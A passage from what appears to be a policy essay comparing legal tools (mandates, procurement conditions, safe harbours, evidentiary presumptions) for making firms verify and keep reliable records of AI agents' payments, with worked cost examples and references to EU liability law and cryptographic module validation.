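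Legislators can also make a richer company liable. Under the European directive, a victim can claim compensation from the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU, and sometimes from the company that stored and shipped the product. A distributor or online marketplace can be liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A large company that builds a small supplier's agent into its own product therefore has a reason to demand good records from the supplier. The reason is stronger if the large company has agreed not to recover its losses from the supplier, as the directive allows for small software makers.

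The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where nobody can pay. A flat levy on software companies would help victims but would charge careful and careless companies the same. Runtime enforcement is more direct, because a bank that capped the agent's transfers at $200,000 a day would limit most losses to an amount the firm could pay.

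### A mandate, a purchasing condition, a safe harbour and a presumption

A law could promote verification without specifying who wins each lawsuit. The main choices distribute the cost differently:

| Rule | Who pays at first | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate: covered deployers must verify | All of them, including those whose agents can do little harm | High costs for small firms, and compliance only on paper |
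| Procurement condition: the government buys only verified agents | Its suppliers, then taxpayers through higher prices | Approval takes longer than the life of a version |
| Safe harbour: verified systems get protection from lawsuits | Deployers that choose to verify, and victims who lose a claim | Protection for a poor check that ran correctly |
| Presumption: a firm without reliable records has to disprove fault | Firms that lack records when a dispute arises | Unjustified claims, and no effect on firms that can't pay |

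Of these rules, only a mandate could reach a firm with no assets before it causes harm, but someone has to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a plan for frontier AI, warns that mandatory assessments would bind developers only as far as the enforcing agency had the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that a government could test the models of about five frontier laboratories itself. No agency could do that for every bookkeeping firm, although software could check the firms' attestations automatically. A mandate can also be late or too weak. The AI Act's logging duties were delayed by 12 to 16 months, partly because the standards were late, and they still allow logs that the operator can rewrite.

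The United States has long used procurement to require independent testing of cryptography. NIST and its Canadian counterpart have validated cryptographic modules, the software and hardware that encrypt data, since 1995. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules. The seller pays an accredited private laboratory to test its module, and the two governments review the results. Sellers then offer the same module to private customers, so banks and hospitals also benefit from work that federal sales helped justify.

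The same programme shows how hard it is to validate something that keeps changing. A certificate covers particular versions of a module, and sellers have often waited more than a year for one. An agency may have to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. AI agents change much faster than encryption software. A procurement rule for agents would work better if it required validation of the attestation system and the enforcement software, which change slowly, and let suppliers replace the model without revalidation. The rule still wouldn't affect a bookkeeping firm with no government clients.

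A safe harbour appeals to companies because it rewards them for verifying. A related proposal, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclose information such as their training data and evaluation methods (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*). A version for agents could protect a deployer that proves it checked each payment.

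But a safe harbour might change few decisions. In the insurance example, a $20,000 check reduced misdirected payments from 15 a year to five, and each one lost $10,000. Without insurance, a firm would buy the check if it bore at least 20% of those losses. A safe harbour that removed all liability for firms that bought the check would lower that threshold to 13%, so only firms bearing between 13% and 20% would change their decision. Firms above 20% would have bought the check anyway, and would now leave their clients with the remaining $50,000 of losses. A firm that bore only 10% would still decline, because it had little liability to escape. The law could reduce the harm to clients by protecting firms only from punitive damages, or only when the check met a standard for how many bad payments it stops.

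A presumption works better when the firm escapes liability because clients can't prove their case. Suppose clients can prove only a tenth of their losses, so the firm pays $15,000 a year without the check. If courts presumed that the firm was at fault whenever it lacked reliable records, it would pay for all 15 misdirected payments, or $150,000. With the check, it would pay $20,000 for the check itself and $50,000 for the five remaining mistakes. The firm would save $80,000, some of which it could spend on receipts to defend itself against unjustified claims.

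Such a rule would cost the state little, and each firm could decide whether its payments were large enough to justify keeping records. A firm whose agent buys $50 of stationery might not need any. Some clients would dispute payments they had approved, but false claims cost American banks little when the banks had the burden of proof over cash-machine withdrawals. A small firm that lost its records in a server fault could also lose a case it deserved to win, so courts would need to let it use other evidence.

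The law would have to define a reliable record, or firms would keep logs they could edit. It could require a signature from someone outside the firm's control, such as the bank, or an attested machine in someone else's data centre. It would also have to stop firms from using contracts to avoid the rule. The European directive already bans such clauses in claims by injured people, but a bookkeeping firm and its business client can usually divide their losses as they like. If the contract makes the client bear nine tenths of every loss regardless of fault, better proof of fault won't change who pays.
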